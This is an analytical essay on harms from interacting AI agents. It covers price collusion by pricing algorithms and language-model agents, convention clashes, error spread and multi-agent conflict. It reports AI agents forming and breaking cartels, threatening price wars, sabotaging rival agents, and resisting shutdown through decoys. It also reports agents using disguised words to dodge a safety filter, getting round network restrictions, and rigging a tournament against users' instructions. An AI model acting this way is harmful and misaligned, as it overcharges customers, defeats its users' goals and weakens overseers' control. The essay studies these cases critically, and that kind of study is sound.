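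Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more than its copies did, because they will have different backgrounds and presumably will not all be Claude models. It still expects agents facing the same situation to behave much more alike than people would. Using models from several developers may add less variety than it seems to, since Yuan and colleagues cite research in which different language models gave very similar outputs.

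### Waymo's cars in a power cut

The taxis in a self-driving fleet have more in common with one another than most groups of agents do. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco turned off traffic lights at major intersections and at one point affected 130,000 customers. Waymo's self-driving taxis froze mid-journey, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025).

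Waymo's *autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) gives the operator's explanation. Its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they occasionally ask for confirmation first. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the outage caused a spike in requests. The backlog delayed some responses, which added to the congestion. Smart Cities Dive reported that Waymo eventually told the fleet to pull over and park so that the cars could return to their depots in waves.

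This fits the description of a correlated failure well. Requesting confirmation now and then is a sensible precaution for one car, but the same software in the same situation led many cars to request it at once. They all shared Waymo's limited capacity to respond. If a company can answer 10 requests a minute and 11 arrive, the queue grows by one a minute. After an hour, a new request has to wait about six minutes, perhaps while the car sits in an intersection.

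The Waymo jam is a weaker example of harm between independent agents because one company ran all the cars, the cars had no conflicting goals, and the company had every reason to prevent the jam. If Waymo had accurately predicted the total number of requests, it could probably have prevented the jam by adding capacity or changing the rule for making requests. Its remedy was a fleet-wide update to give the cars more information about regional power cuts.

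It is also unclear how much of the harm the cars caused. eWEEK's *Waymo to Update Robotaxi Software After SF Blackout Exposes Navigation Gaps* quotes Waymo as saying that the scale of the outage and the number of disabled lights mainly caused the gridlock. Waymo has an interest in that conclusion, though it accepted that its own delays contributed.

Waymo's cars caused another jam on 4 July 2026, when dozens became stranded in heavy traffic after fireworks in San Francisco's Presidio district. Some ran out of power and needed towing, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). This incident is harder to classify, because a crowd leaving an event can trap cars even if they haven't all made the same mistake.

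## Price collusion without an agreement

Companies whose pricing programs keep prices high have much less reason to intervene than Waymo had with its traffic jams, because they profit from the high prices at their customers' expense.

### Why prices should fall, and why they may not

Suppose two shops sell the same drink and each pays $1.50 a bottle for it. If one charges $3, the other can charge $2.99 and take nearly all the customers. The first can then charge $2.98, and so on down to about $1.50, where neither shop gains by changing its price alone. Economists call this Bertrand competition, and selling at cost is its Nash equilibrium.

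This assumes that the shops compete only once. If they compete every day, a shop that cuts its price also has to think about tomorrow. Let *M* be the daily profit from selling to everyone at the high price. Two shops that both keep the price high earn *M*/2 a day each. A shop that undercuts slightly earns almost *M* today, but if the other then sells at cost forever, it earns nothing afterwards. If *δ* is the value of each day's profit relative to the day before, keeping the price high pays as long as

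(*M*/2) ÷ (1 − *δ*) ≥ *M*

which means that *δ* must be at least ½. With *n* shops the limit is 1 − 1/*n*, or 0.9 for ten shops. Programs that change prices every few minutes can easily meet it, because profit a few minutes from now is worth practically as much as profit now.

The shops can keep prices high without communicating if each expects the other to respond to a price cut by cutting its own price. A program that predicts its rivals' reactions well therefore has more reason to keep prices high than one that ignores those reactions.

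### Programs that learned to punish price cuts

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) tested whether simple learning programs would start colluding on their own. Two programs set prices for similar but not identical products. Nobody instructed them to collude, they could not communicate, and they knew nothing about the market at the start.

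They used Q-learning, a method that keeps a table of how much profit each action is likely to bring in each situation. Each program could choose among 15 prices and remembered only the last pair of prices, so its table had 15 × 15 × 15, or 3,375, entries. After each period it updated one entry:

new value = (1 − *α*) × old value + *α* × (profit now + *δ* × best value available next)

Here *α* is the speed of learning. The programs began by choosing prices at random and experimented less and less as time went on.

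Calvano and colleagues measured the programs' profits on a scale where 0 is the profit from ordinary competition and 1 is the profit if a single owner set both prices. Across 10,000 combinations of settings, the programs averaged between 0.7 and 0.9. In the combination they examined most closely, the average over 1,000 sessions was 0.85. It fell to 0.64 with three sellers and 0.56 with four.

High prices alone do not prove collusion, since sellers may overcharge by mistake. Calvano and colleagues cite research on pricing systems that ignore rivals when they estimate demand. Such a system underestimates how many customers a higher price will drive away, so it charges too much. Better predictions would lower the price, because the overcharging results from a failure to anticipate.

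To rule this out, the researchers waited until the programs had settled on their prices, then forced one of them to cut its price for a single period. The other program cut its own price in the next period, and both usually returned to their old prices within five to seven periods. For example, when both had been charging 1.78 for a product that cost them 1, the other program dropped its price to about 1.54. The program that was forced to cut its price ended up worse off in more than 95% of cases, and on average it lost 3–4% of its long-run profit.

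When a program was forced to cut its price slightly, it usually cut the price further as soon as it regained control, even though its rival's last price was still high. Calvano and colleagues take this as a sign that the program anticipated punishment. The programs also priced almost competitively when they gave little weight to future profits, or when they had no memory and so could not respond to a rival's price cut. These results are strong evidence that expected retaliation kept prices up, even though the programs contained only a table of numbers.

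### Slow learners and unstable markets

Critics of these results point to how long the programs took to learn. At typical settings, they needed about 850,000 periods before their behavior stabilized. If each period lasted five minutes, learning would take about eight years, and few companies would let a program experiment with real prices for that long.

Calvano and colleagues reply that profits began to rise long before learning was complete, and that a company could train its program in a simulation first. But training against one rival transfers poorly to another. When they paired trained programs with new opponents, average profit on their scale fell from 0.85 to about 0.2. Profit then rose again, and the programs settled in less than a tenth of the original time, at a somewhat lower profit than with their original rivals.

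Real markets are also less stable than the simulation. Random changes in demand lowered the average only to between 0.7 and 0.8. When a competitor entered and left at random, the average fell below 0.6, and cutting the price was profitable in a sizeable share of cases. Calvano and colleagues tested these complications one at a time, so a market with several at once might be more competitive. They also left out lasting changes in one company's costs, which would make it hard for a rival to tell whether a price cut was an attack or the result of cheaper supplies.

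### German petrol stations

*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) answers some of these doubts with data from a real market, German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Germany makes petrol prices public, which helps researchers and lets the software track every rival's prices.

The researchers had no record of which stations had bought the software, so they looked for sudden changes in four measures: how often a station changed its price, how fast it reacted to rivals, and how strongly it responded to oil prices and to the weather (Clark and Ershov, 2023). They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these changed abruptly within four weeks. About 20% of stations met this test, mostly in the summer of 2017.

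Stations that adopt the software may differ from others in ways that also affect their profits. To reduce this problem, the researchers predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted, since a brand's headquarters may help pay for the software. They estimated that adoption raised margins by about 15%. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted, to almost 40% above those in markets where none had. These percentages apply to the station's margin over its costs, so the price at the pump rose by a much smaller percentage.

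Stations without local competitors saw no such gain. This is the most informative result, because software that only predicted demand better should have helped them too. After every station in a market had adopted the software, each was also more likely to respond to a rival's price cut by immediately cutting its own price, but no more likely to follow a price rise.

The study does not show that the programs learned to do this independently. According to Harrington (2024), many German stations used software from one developer, a2i Systems. If neighbouring stations had the same supplier, the supplier's design or pooled data might explain part of the increase. Clark and Ershov acknowledge that nobody could directly observe which software competing stations used, and they know of no direct evidence of wrongdoing by the companies.

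### Language models that avoid price wars

Language models don't need to learn slowly, because they already know a great deal about business before they set their first price. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) tested pairs of GPT-4 agents for only 300 periods in nearly the same simulated market that Calvano and colleagues had used. Each agent saw up to 100 periods of prices and its own sales, and wrote plans for its next turn. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit, and did not mention collusion or reveal that the competitor was a program.

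Fish and colleagues compared two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs of each. One version told the agent to avoid actions that "undermine profitability", and the other said that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales. Both led to prices above the competitive level, but prices were much higher with the first version, and combined profits came close to those of a monopoly. In some runs prices went above the monopoly level, which reduces the sellers' own profits, so better prediction by the agents would have helped customers a little in those runs.

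The agents' written plans may help explain why. Fish and colleagues went back to early points in each run and replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars, taken from other runs. The agents then set substantially higher prices, which shows that such a plan affects behaviour. But the wish to avoid price wars is probably only part of the explanation, since only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the original plans mentioned a price war by name.

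The main result held when the researchers added noise, gave the sellers unequal demand or paired different kinds of agents. It also held with GPT-5.2, a much more capable model. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes another experiment, in which companies run by language models sold several goods and divided the markets among themselves without communicating.

Agents reach an understanding faster when they can talk. In August 2026, Anthropic reported a Bertrand game in which three to eight agents bought at the same wholesale price and each sought its own profit. Given a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. One agent had already written in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin".

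Without the channel, the agents used a public list of prices to match one another to the penny. Anthropic counts this as collusion too, but the evidence is weaker. Sellers in perfect Bertrand competition also charge identical prices, and Anthropic does not report how far above the wholesale price these agents stayed.

### Cartels among vending machines

The most openly collusive agents have appeared in Vending-Bench Arena, a test from the AI safety company Andon Labs. Several models each run a simulated vending machine in the same place for a simulated year, and each tries to end up with as much money as possible. They can email one another, and customers almost always buy the cheapest product. Claude Opus 4.6 recruited all three competitors into a price-fixing cartel, according to the website Claude World.

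Its successors differed in whether they proposed price fixing. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes five Arena runs in which only Claude Fable 5 proposed it. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals and GPT-5.5 never did. In Andon Labs' other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. With so few runs, chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide about one time in ten.

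These cartels were often fragile. In a test in July 2026, the agents were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle when GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. According to a TechCrunch article quoted by Reece (2026), the others agreed and Sol immediately cut its own price to $2.14. Three sellers sharing the customers equally at $2.15 would each have made 65 cents for every three bottles sold. By charging a cent less and taking all the customers, Sol could make $1.92 (3 × 64 cents). Claude Opus 5 broke 11 truces across all the runs, against two for GPT and one for Kimi K3 (TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*).

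Broken promises do not necessarily restore competition. When Sol broke its promise, its customers saved one cent a bottle but still paid 43% more than the drinks had cost. Prices fall much further only if the other sellers retaliate and the price war lasts. In Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Opus 4.8 threatened a price war to hold a cartel together, telling a competitor that it had "far deeper reserves" and asking it to restore the agreed prices.

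Training seems to have contributed to this behaviour. Anderson reports that Anthropic blamed the lying and the cartels on training in business tasks and in resisting hostile agents. Anthropic left out both kinds of training for Opus 4.8, and Anderson writes that the behaviours then disappeared. Andon Labs found that most did, but that Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, though less often than earlier models. In one run, it joined a cartel and then raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34%.

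Leaving out the training may also have made the model easier to exploit. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 reports that the model was somewhat less robust than Opus 4.7 in several settings, including against hidden malicious instructions. In Andon Labs' single-player test, it sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent suppliers as Opus 4.7 did. The two models differ in other ways, so the change in training may not explain all of the difference. But exercises meant to stop an agent from being exploited could plausibly also have taught it to exploit others.

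### Who failed to foresee the harm

A shop owner who tells a program to maximise profit may never think about collusion, so the harm can surprise the owner even if the program predicted everything relevant to its goal. The Q-learning programs had no information about customers' losses, but they learned how their rivals would react. The GPT-4 agents that wrote about avoiding price wars also reasoned sensibly about their competitors. In both cases the agents anticipated each other well, which helped keep prices high.

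The agents in the Arena knew more. Fable 5 called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", then later in the same run considered presenting it as "market stabilization" with "plausible deniability". Opus 4.8 wondered whether another agent might report it for collusion and went ahead. Neither agent failed to anticipate the harm, and their conduct arguably comes close to malice, because a cartel's extra profit comes directly from overcharging customers, just as Navinder Sarao's profit depended on misleading other traders.

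The models often knew they were in a simulation, where no real customer could lose money, so they might behave better in a real shop. But in Anthropic's break-in tests, Claude models attacked real companies while describing them as simulated, so models can't be relied on to recognize a real shop and behave better there.

Better foresight would help only if the owners wanted to prevent the harm. An owner who expects a fine might forbid the agent to discuss prices with competitors, but one who expects higher profits and no fine has a reason to leave the agent alone.

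### Why competition law struggles with silence

The owners' risk of a fine depends largely on whether the agents put anything in writing. Competition law generally targets agreements between rivals, and an email proposing a minimum price is the kind of evidence prosecutors look for. A company would probably struggle to blame its software. Daniel Glad, a senior official at the US Justice Department, said that "'The model did it' is not compliance" in 2026 remarks that Fish and colleagues quote.

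Cases without an agreement are much harder. Clark and Ershov wrote in 2023 that a company's independent decision to adopt pricing software would not break the competition laws of most jurisdictions, even if high prices followed. Requiring an agreement makes sense, because a shop that sees its neighbour's price and decides not to undercut it has made an ordinary business decision. A court that forbade this would have to say what the shop should have charged.

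Investigators can test pricing software in ways they cannot test human sellers. Calvano and colleagues suggest that authorities could obtain a suspicious program and test it in a copy of its market. Clark and Ershov propose testing programs before companies use them and flagging those that respond to rivals' price cuts in order to keep prices high. But honest competitors also cut prices after a rival does, to win back customers, so a test would have to distinguish retaliation from competition. Language models make this harder, because the instructions in the GPT-4 experiments did not mention collusion, and a small change in wording led to very different prices.

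Lawyers have had more grounds for a case when competitors share a supplier. By 2023, plaintiffs had filed more than 20 lawsuits against RealPage, claiming that its rent-recommendation software let landlords coordinate. Algorithms may also reduce competition without shared software. *Homogeneous Algorithms Can Reduce Competition in Personalized Pricing* (2025) uses a theoretical model to show that customers are worse off as competitors' algorithms become more alike, and that companies may accept less accurate predictions in return for better coordination.

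Prices can also rise without any collusion, even tacit collusion. Brown and MacKay (2019), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, show that simple programs that respond to rivals' prices can raise prices in a competitive equilibrium. Because antitrust law cannot address this harm, *Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response* (2022) argues for regulating when and how companies set prices. For example, if sellers could change prices only once a day, a shop that cut its price would keep the extra customers for a day, rather than a few minutes, before its rivals could respond.

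## Clashing conventions and conflicting goals

Sellers that collude harm their customers by coordinating, but other agents fail to coordinate even when they want the same thing. In an experiment for their 2025 survey, Hammond and colleagues put two simulated cars on a two-lane road with an ambulance approaching from behind. Under American rules, drivers make way by moving right, while under the Indian rules in the experiment, they move left. Either rule works if both cars follow it, but if one goes right and the other left, they block the road.

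Language models chose the cars' moves. The researchers trained one copy of GPT-3.5 further on questions and answers about American rules, and another on Indian ones. An image-reading model described each road scene in writing, and each driving model replied with a move, such as changing to the right lane or keeping its speed. The cars had no shared history to help them predict each other's moves. They blocked the ambulance in 31 of 40 simulations (77.5%), while cars run by models without the extra training did so in 2 of 40 (5%).

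GPT-3.5 dates from 2022, and Hammond and colleagues acknowledge that their simple setup may not reflect real cars, which have complex sensors and steer continuously. With only forty simulations, the true failure rates could plausibly be anywhere from about 62% to 88% and from about 1% to 17%, though that still leaves a wide gap. A more important limitation is that Hammond and colleagues do not report results for two cars trained on the same country's rules, so the extra training itself may have caused some of the failures.

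Accurately predicting the other car's move would solve this problem, because neither car gains anything by blocking an ambulance. But knowing where the other car trained is not enough, because both might switch sides to suit each other and still block the road. If the cars could communicate briefly, one could announce its side and the other could follow. Hammond and colleagues point out that neither would have a reason to lie.

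Clashing conventions also explain why testing an agent alone is a poor guide to how it will do with others. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, a designer can find a strategy that guarantees at least a certain result against any opponent. When agents share a goal, there may be many good strategies that don't work together, and then no single strategy is safe with every partner.

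Newer agents still have this problem. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (2026) describes a coding system that divided one job among several agents. One agent wrote a function that returned a file's permissions as a number, while another wrote tests that expected text such as "755". Both formats are normal, but the agents had not agreed on one.

An instruction to share a goal also doesn't guarantee that agents will act as if they do. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), each agent needed information that others held, and agents lost nothing by sending it. Some of the eight models withheld useful information even though they were told to maximise the group's success and gained nothing by withholding it. A better forecast would not help much if an agent already knows what its partner needs and doesn't send it.

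### One program, three languages

In the experiment that Anthropic reported in August 2026, the agents could not all succeed. Three copies of the same Claude model each worked on a separate virtual machine (a computer simulated in software), and a fourth machine ran a Python program. Anthropic told each copy to convert that program to a different language, such as Rust, Go or TypeScript, without telling it about the other copies. It watched each group for four hours and ran 120 such episodes per model.

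Each request was reasonable by itself. According to *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (2026), programmers on large software projects commonly pursue separate tasks on the same code, and their agents may be unaware of one another. But few teams would order three incompatible conversions at once and give every agent full control of the machine. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026), a blog post about the experiment, points out that the researchers supplied both the contradictory tasks and the administrator access, which makes the experiment closer to a stress test. The results are therefore better evidence of how agents behave in such a conflict than of how often one will start.

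### From surprise to sabotage

An agent that believes it is working alone first notices the conflict when the version it has just installed stops running or a program in another language appears in its place. All the models that Anthropic tested quickly assumed that the other agents were obstructing them on purpose. They protected their own work and began to sabotage everyone else's. Some agents disguised their own code as another agent's, disabled the other agents' accounts, or wrote programs that repeatedly shut down their rivals' programs.

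It is easy to see how an agent could reach the wrong conclusion. Suppose it thinks there is a 10% chance that someone is obstructing it and a 90% chance that the first disappearance was a glitch. Someone obstructing it would remove the program again 90% of the time, whereas a glitch would recur only 5% of the time. If the program disappears a second time, the chance of obstruction rises to

(0.1 × 0.9) ÷ (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.05) ≈ 0.67

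The arithmetic is correct, but the agent has left out a third explanation, that a colleague has a different assignment. Such a colleague would also replace the program 90% of the time, just by doing the job. If the agent had started with a 10% chance of obstruction, a 30% chance of a colleague with a different assignment and a 60% chance of a glitch, the second disappearance would have raised the chance of the colleague explanation to about 69% and that of obstruction to only 23%.

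Once the agent retaliates, its mistaken belief starts to come true, because the colleague faces real sabotage and has a good reason to fight back. The colleague's countermeasures then look like confirmation that it was hostile all along. Both agents can read the latest evidence correctly and still be wrong about how the fight began.

Anthropic had already seen a conflict like this by accident. Its June 2026 safety report on Claude Mythos 5 describes agents that were meant to solve mathematics problems separately. A setup fault sometimes started several of them in the same workspace, where they shared files, tools and a limit on requests to an outside service. Many shut down other agents in their workspace and tried to avoid being shut down themselves by disguising their programs or launching decoys. Some wrongly blamed a safety filter, which they thought was searching their reasoning for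 forbidden words, and decided to use a disguised vocabulary.

These agents competed for shared resources, but their mathematics problems did not set them against one another. Anthropic found only this one instance when monitoring its internal use, and classed such fights as very rare. Still, the case shows that agents can start fighting without a researcher giving them contradictory orders.

### How the fights ended

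Anthropic sorted the 120 episodes for each model by outcome. In some, one agent won by force, usually by taking away the others' access. In others, all but one agent gave up and refused to take part. An episode counted as a truce only if every agent agreed on a resolution. Some episodes were still unsettled after four hours.

Claude Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of its episodes, or about 118 of 120. Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models usually settled within two hours. Most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled, and the unsettled ones numbered in the dozens.

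Agents that made peace had usually worked out that the others were following different instructions. They left written apologies, removed their harmful code, explained the contradiction and asked for a human to step in. An Opus 4.8 agent wrote that its peers had acted with integrity and that it had "behaved badly".

The 98% figure makes Mythos 5 look more peaceful than it was, because it describes only how episodes ended. In some episodes with Mythos 5 and its predecessor, Mythos Preview, one agent won by force and later undid its actions so that all three could agree. Anthropic found that models of this class often locked out the others before resolving the conflict productively. A more capable model can act forcefully sooner, and Anthropic does not report how much damage the agents did before they settled the conflict.

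All three agents in an episode were also copies of one model, so when a copy of Mythos 5 proposed a truce, the other two were likely to find the proposal sensible. Tests that use only identical copies cannot show whether agents from different developers would find it harder to agree or would be less likely to escalate together.

### Whether better foresight would have prevented them

Anthropic suspects that success depends partly on whether a model considers what the others are thinking and foresees how they will react. It attributes the worst escalation to Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, which were repeatedly unable to consider the goals of others. If that is the whole explanation, these conflicts happen mainly because models fail to anticipate each other's reactions, and they should become rarer as models improve. The newer models' better record is consistent with this.

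The agents' written reasoning fits less well. One Opus 4.6 agent planned to make its Rust program identify itself as the TypeScript version, so that a rival's monitoring program would leave it alone. An Opus 4.8 agent expected the others to search for its program and gave it an innocent-looking name. Both agents anticipated their rivals' next moves well enough to evade them. They seem to have thought much less about why the rivals were making those moves, though working that out could have ended the fight.

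A Mythos Preview agent came closer to understanding the whole situation. It considered removing the other two agents' access, which it called "Very aggressive, potentially harmful to real colleagues", and weighed that harm against an endless fight that would leave the system unusable. Anthropic quotes this reasoning alongside its account of fights that ended by force, but doesn't say whether this agent went ahead. If it did, it had foreseen the harm and judged it acceptable.

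Anthropic's June report contains clearer examples of agents acting despite a foreseen problem, though these agents were working on their own tasks. One Mythos 5 agent got round a restriction on its network access after writing that this could count as evading security controls. In some cases of reckless or destructive behaviour, tools for examining the model's internal activity also indicated that the model recognised an action as a transgression while taking it.

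Rivals can also anticipate each other well and escalate anyway. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play opposing leaders in simulated nuclear crises. The models reasoned about their adversaries' beliefs, anticipated their actions and tried to deceive them. Threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance, and conflict accelerated when both sides found each other's threats credible. No model chose accommodation or withdrawal, even under acute pressure, although models sometimes reduced the level of violence. Because the models were playing rival leaders, the results may be weak evidence of how they would treat a colleague's software. But the results do count against the idea that agents escalate only because they cannot anticipate what the other side will do.

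A simple calculation helps separate the two causes in the language experiment. Suppose finishing its task is worth 10 to an agent and any other result is worth nothing. An endless fight is then worth 0 to all three agents. A fair contest gives each agent a one-in-three chance of finishing, worth about 3.3. A race to lock out the others is also worth about 3.3, minus any damage from the fighting, if each agent is equally likely to succeed first. Three evenly matched agents that foresaw all this would therefore prefer the contest.

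But an agent that was sure of striking first could expect 10 from a lockout, so better foresight would give it more reason to use force. Perfect prediction would prevent the endless fight, which nobody wants, but it would protect the slower agents only if the fastest one cared about them or their users, or if something stopped it from locking them out.

Mythos 5 could use force but nearly always ended with a truce, so something besides its skill at prediction may have contributed. A forum user who linked to Anthropic's results guessed that the company had deliberately trained the model to cooperate. If so, the truces depend partly on a disposition that further training could strengthen or weaken. Anderson worries that training could weaken it. As training rewards agents more aggressively for finishing tasks, overeager agents may turn smaller and smaller mistakes into conflict, even where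 everyone expected them to cooperate. Training agents to resist exploitation might also tie them more closely to their current goals and make them harder to correct.

### Peace at the users' expense

In several episodes, Mythos 5 agents settled the dispute with a tournament, agreeing to compare the program's performance in each language and adopt the winner. The agent working in Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral to the others but probably favour Rust. In its reasoning, it called the proposal "self-serving but genuinely principled" and reminded itself not to appear to be choosing a convenient measure. Rust won, and the other two agents gave up the program, abandoning their users' instructions.

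*The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* argues that the agents' truce succeeded but the delegation failed for two of the three users. That is true, but the tasks were incompatible, so at least two users would have been disappointed whatever the agents did. A negotiated end was better than an endless fight. It is harder to say whether the agents were entitled to choose which user would get what they wanted.

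A user might want the program in Go because the company's engineers know Go, or in TypeScript because the rest of the product uses it. A speed test would not account for either reason. The three users might have compared such reasons and agreed on Go, even if the Rust version ran faster. By holding their own tournament, the agents based the decision on performance instead of the users' needs, and the agent that proposed the test had a stake in the result.

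In Sourbut and colleagues' terms for delegation, the agents solved a cooperation problem but created a control problem. Anthropic sees a similar trade-off, in that developers want agents to work for hours without supervision but also to stop and ask a person when instructions turn out to conflict. The agents that made peace and then asked for a human did both. Those that held a tournament accepted the result politely, but they had still made the decision themselves.

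Agents can sometimes avoid this choice if they learn about each other before they start. In a demonstration in *MPAC* (2026), two agents with different principals announced their plans, found that both wanted to edit the same files, and independently proposed that an urgent security fix should go first. But the second task in that case could wait, whereas no order of work would have let all three language agents keep their program in the language their user wanted.

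Agents that readily make such bargains, setting aside their instructions in order to avoid conflict, might also set them aside when other agents propose a cartel or a shared way of cheating. Anderson describes this as a difficult balance, because developers want agents that stick to their assigned goals when a group tempts them away, but don't pursue those goals so stubbornly that they fight everyone who gets in the way.

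### When a mistake becomes an attack

Each language agent starts an episode blind, in the sense of the restaurant examples, because it has no indication that anyone else is using the machine. Its first interference with another agent's work is therefore an accident. When it assumes that the other agent is hostile, it makes an error of judgement, perhaps a careless one if it could have checked. But when it disables a rival's account or disguises a program to get past the rival's defences, it aims to make the rival fail. That meets the definition of malice as aiming at harm, or at a goal known to require harm, even though the agent's original task did not require any.

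The agent might reply that it was defending itself. Criminal law has dealt with people in a similar position. In California, someone who kills out of an honest but unreasonable belief that they must defend themselves is guilty of manslaughter, not murder. The mistake reduces the blame, but the killing is still deliberate.

These fights are hard to label, and Anthropic's own reports describe them differently. The June report describes Mythos 5 agents shutting one another down and launching decoys, but states that the monitoring found no "overtly malicious actions". The August report describes similar behaviour by agents in the language experiment as malicious and calls some of their code malware. The difference could reflect the severity of the sabotage, but both descriptions are defensible because the agents had no wish to hurt anyone when they started and later did harm on purpose.

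It is therefore more useful to ask what an agent believed and intended at each step than to give the whole episode a single label, because the same information can have different effects at different times. If Anthropic had told each agent at the start about the other two and their tasks, the agents would have had little reason to suspect hostility. An hour later, the same message would have corrected the original mistake, but by then the agents would have done real damage and had real attacks to fear.

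How an agent responds to the correction can also help show why it attacked. The agents that apologised and removed their harmful code once they understood the contradiction acted as one would expect if they had been driven by a false belief. If an agent still locks out its rivals when it knows they are colleagues with their own instructions, that false belief cannot explain its behaviour.

If an episode had taken place in an ordinary office, each of its three users would have asked for a routine conversion and might have come back four hours later to find the system unusable. The users would have neither foreseen nor intended the harm, even though their agents had inflicted much of it deliberately.

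## How errors and cheating spread between agents

The language agents fought because each drew the wrong conclusion from what it saw. Agents that cooperate can also adopt one another's wrong conclusions. Suppose a research agent guesses a company's revenue, a second agent copies the figure into a summary, and a third, writing a report, finds it in both the first agent's work and the summary. The third agent seems to have two sources, but both rest on the same guess.

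The difference can be large. Suppose an agent answers yes-or-no questions correctly 80% of the time, and yes and no are equally likely. If three such agents reach the same answer independently, the chance that they are right is

0.8³ ÷ (0.8³ + 0.2³) ≈ 0.98

If the second and third agents copied the first, their shared answer is still only 80% likely to be right. A reader who doesn't know about the copying will expect it to be wrong about once in 65 times, but it will be wrong once in five. Knowing where each answer came from would solve this problem, because nobody gains from the mistake.

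### Errors that nobody corrects

In the MAST study of failed multi-agent runs, Cemri and colleagues found three broad sources of failure: system design, poor coordination between agents, and weak checking of results. Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* that such categories leave out much of what happens between agents, such as how a weak claim comes to dominate a discussion through repetition.

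Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, used a Claude model to find where each error began in 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems, a few of them from the MAST collection. Half of the errors entered within the first 18% of the run. In 72% of the runs, some message or observation contradicted the error before the run failed, but in 88% of those cases, or about 60 runs, no agent acted on it. The exact figures may be off, since a model did the labelling.

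Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a coworker called Alex Turner where to find some code. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent its remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply.

Pitre and colleagues compared 3,211 failed debates between agents with 500 successful ones, because failed runs alone cannot show that ignoring evidence causes failure. Successful groups might ignore it just as often. About 91% of the successful debates also contained at least one error, and faulty reasoning was equally common in both groups, at 35%. But agents agreed too early in 71% of the failed debates and 20% of the successful ones. They also failed to recover from errors in 94% of the failed debates and 37% of the successful ones, though this difference is partly true by definition, since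 a group that ends with the wrong answer has not corrected itself.

Problems with reaching agreement became more common in the second round, when agents first saw one another's answers. Increasing the group from three agents to seven reduced reasoning errors but made the group more likely to suppress a correct minority answer, and the overall failure rate did not change significantly. Letting agents look up documents helped much more, cutting failures from 74.6% to 36.4% on two sets of questions. This is consistent with agents copying one another, since a document can add independent evidence while another agent may only repeat what it has just read. Pitre and colleagues used open-weight models, some quite small, so stronger models may debate better.

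Errors can also arise as messages pass between agents. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) delayed, damaged or removed messages in nearly 16,000 runs, and about 80% of those runs failed. Among failures with complete records, 20.7% gave no immediate sign that anything was wrong, but the share was 76.2% when part of a message was missing. If a list of five findings loses the last two, it still looks like a complete list, so the next agent has no reason to ask for more.

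Groups with a flat structure completed 53% of their tasks despite the faults, while groups arranged in a chain or a hierarchy completed about 3%. Zhou and colleagues attribute most of this difference to cases where the flat structure gave an agent a second route to the same evidence. In a matched comparison, switching to that structure rescued 19–27% of the failed runs. Switching to a different model rescued at most 4.5%, apparently because even a more capable agent can't do much when the evidence never reaches it.

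### When to believe another agent

An agent will pass on errors if it believes everything it reads, but it gains little from working with other agents if it never believes them. Anthropic tested for both problems in the research it published in August 2026.

In the first test, an agent made 10 to 15 decisions about a world it could not see, such as which of two routes to take. Four scripted scouts sent it partly overlapping reports, and one scout lied at a fixed rate. Nobody told the agent that a scout might be unreliable, but a lie would eventually contradict the honest scouts' reports. At higher lying rates, the accuracy of Claude Sonnet models fell to about 62%, while Claude Mythos 5 stayed near 85%.

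In the second test, each agent in a group of four received some facts about a choice between two options, such as which of two candidates to hire. The facts known to all four agents favored the worse option, while the facts known to only one agent favored the better one. The agents discussed the choice and then voted. Mythos 5 groups chose the better option in about 85% of 400 episodes. Groups of other Claude models did so in only 17–36%, which is worse than the 50% expected from guessing, although a single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time.

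Making agents more suspicious would help in the first test and hurt in the second. Suppose a group is choosing between Ann and Ben for a job. The facts everyone knows favour Ann by four to one. One agent reports a further fact that, if true, favours Ben by twenty to one. If the others believe it, the odds become five to one for Ben.

But suppose they think the agent might be lying, and that a liar would make the same claim whoever was the better candidate. An honest agent would make it every time if Ben were better and one time in twenty if Ann were. If *t* is the probability that the agent is honest, its claim now favours Ben by

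1 ÷ (1 − 0.95*t*)

to one. When *t* is 0.9, this is about 6.9, which is still enough to outweigh the shared facts. When *t* is 0.5, it is only 1.9, and the group hires Ann. The group has to be at least 79% sure that the agent is honest before it will choose Ben. The same doubt would protect a listener from the lying scout, because it makes every claim count for less.

A better rule would distinguish claims that other reports contradict from claims that are merely outnumbered. The honest scouts' reports contradicted the liar's, but nothing the group knew about Ann contradicted the fact about Ben. This rule would do well in both of Anthropic's tests, but it would fail against a liar whose claims nobody else could check.

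Mythos 5 did well in both tests, which suggests that more capable models can learn when to trust. The agents in the second test had no reason to mislead one another, so their mistakes came from how they handled information, not from their incentives.

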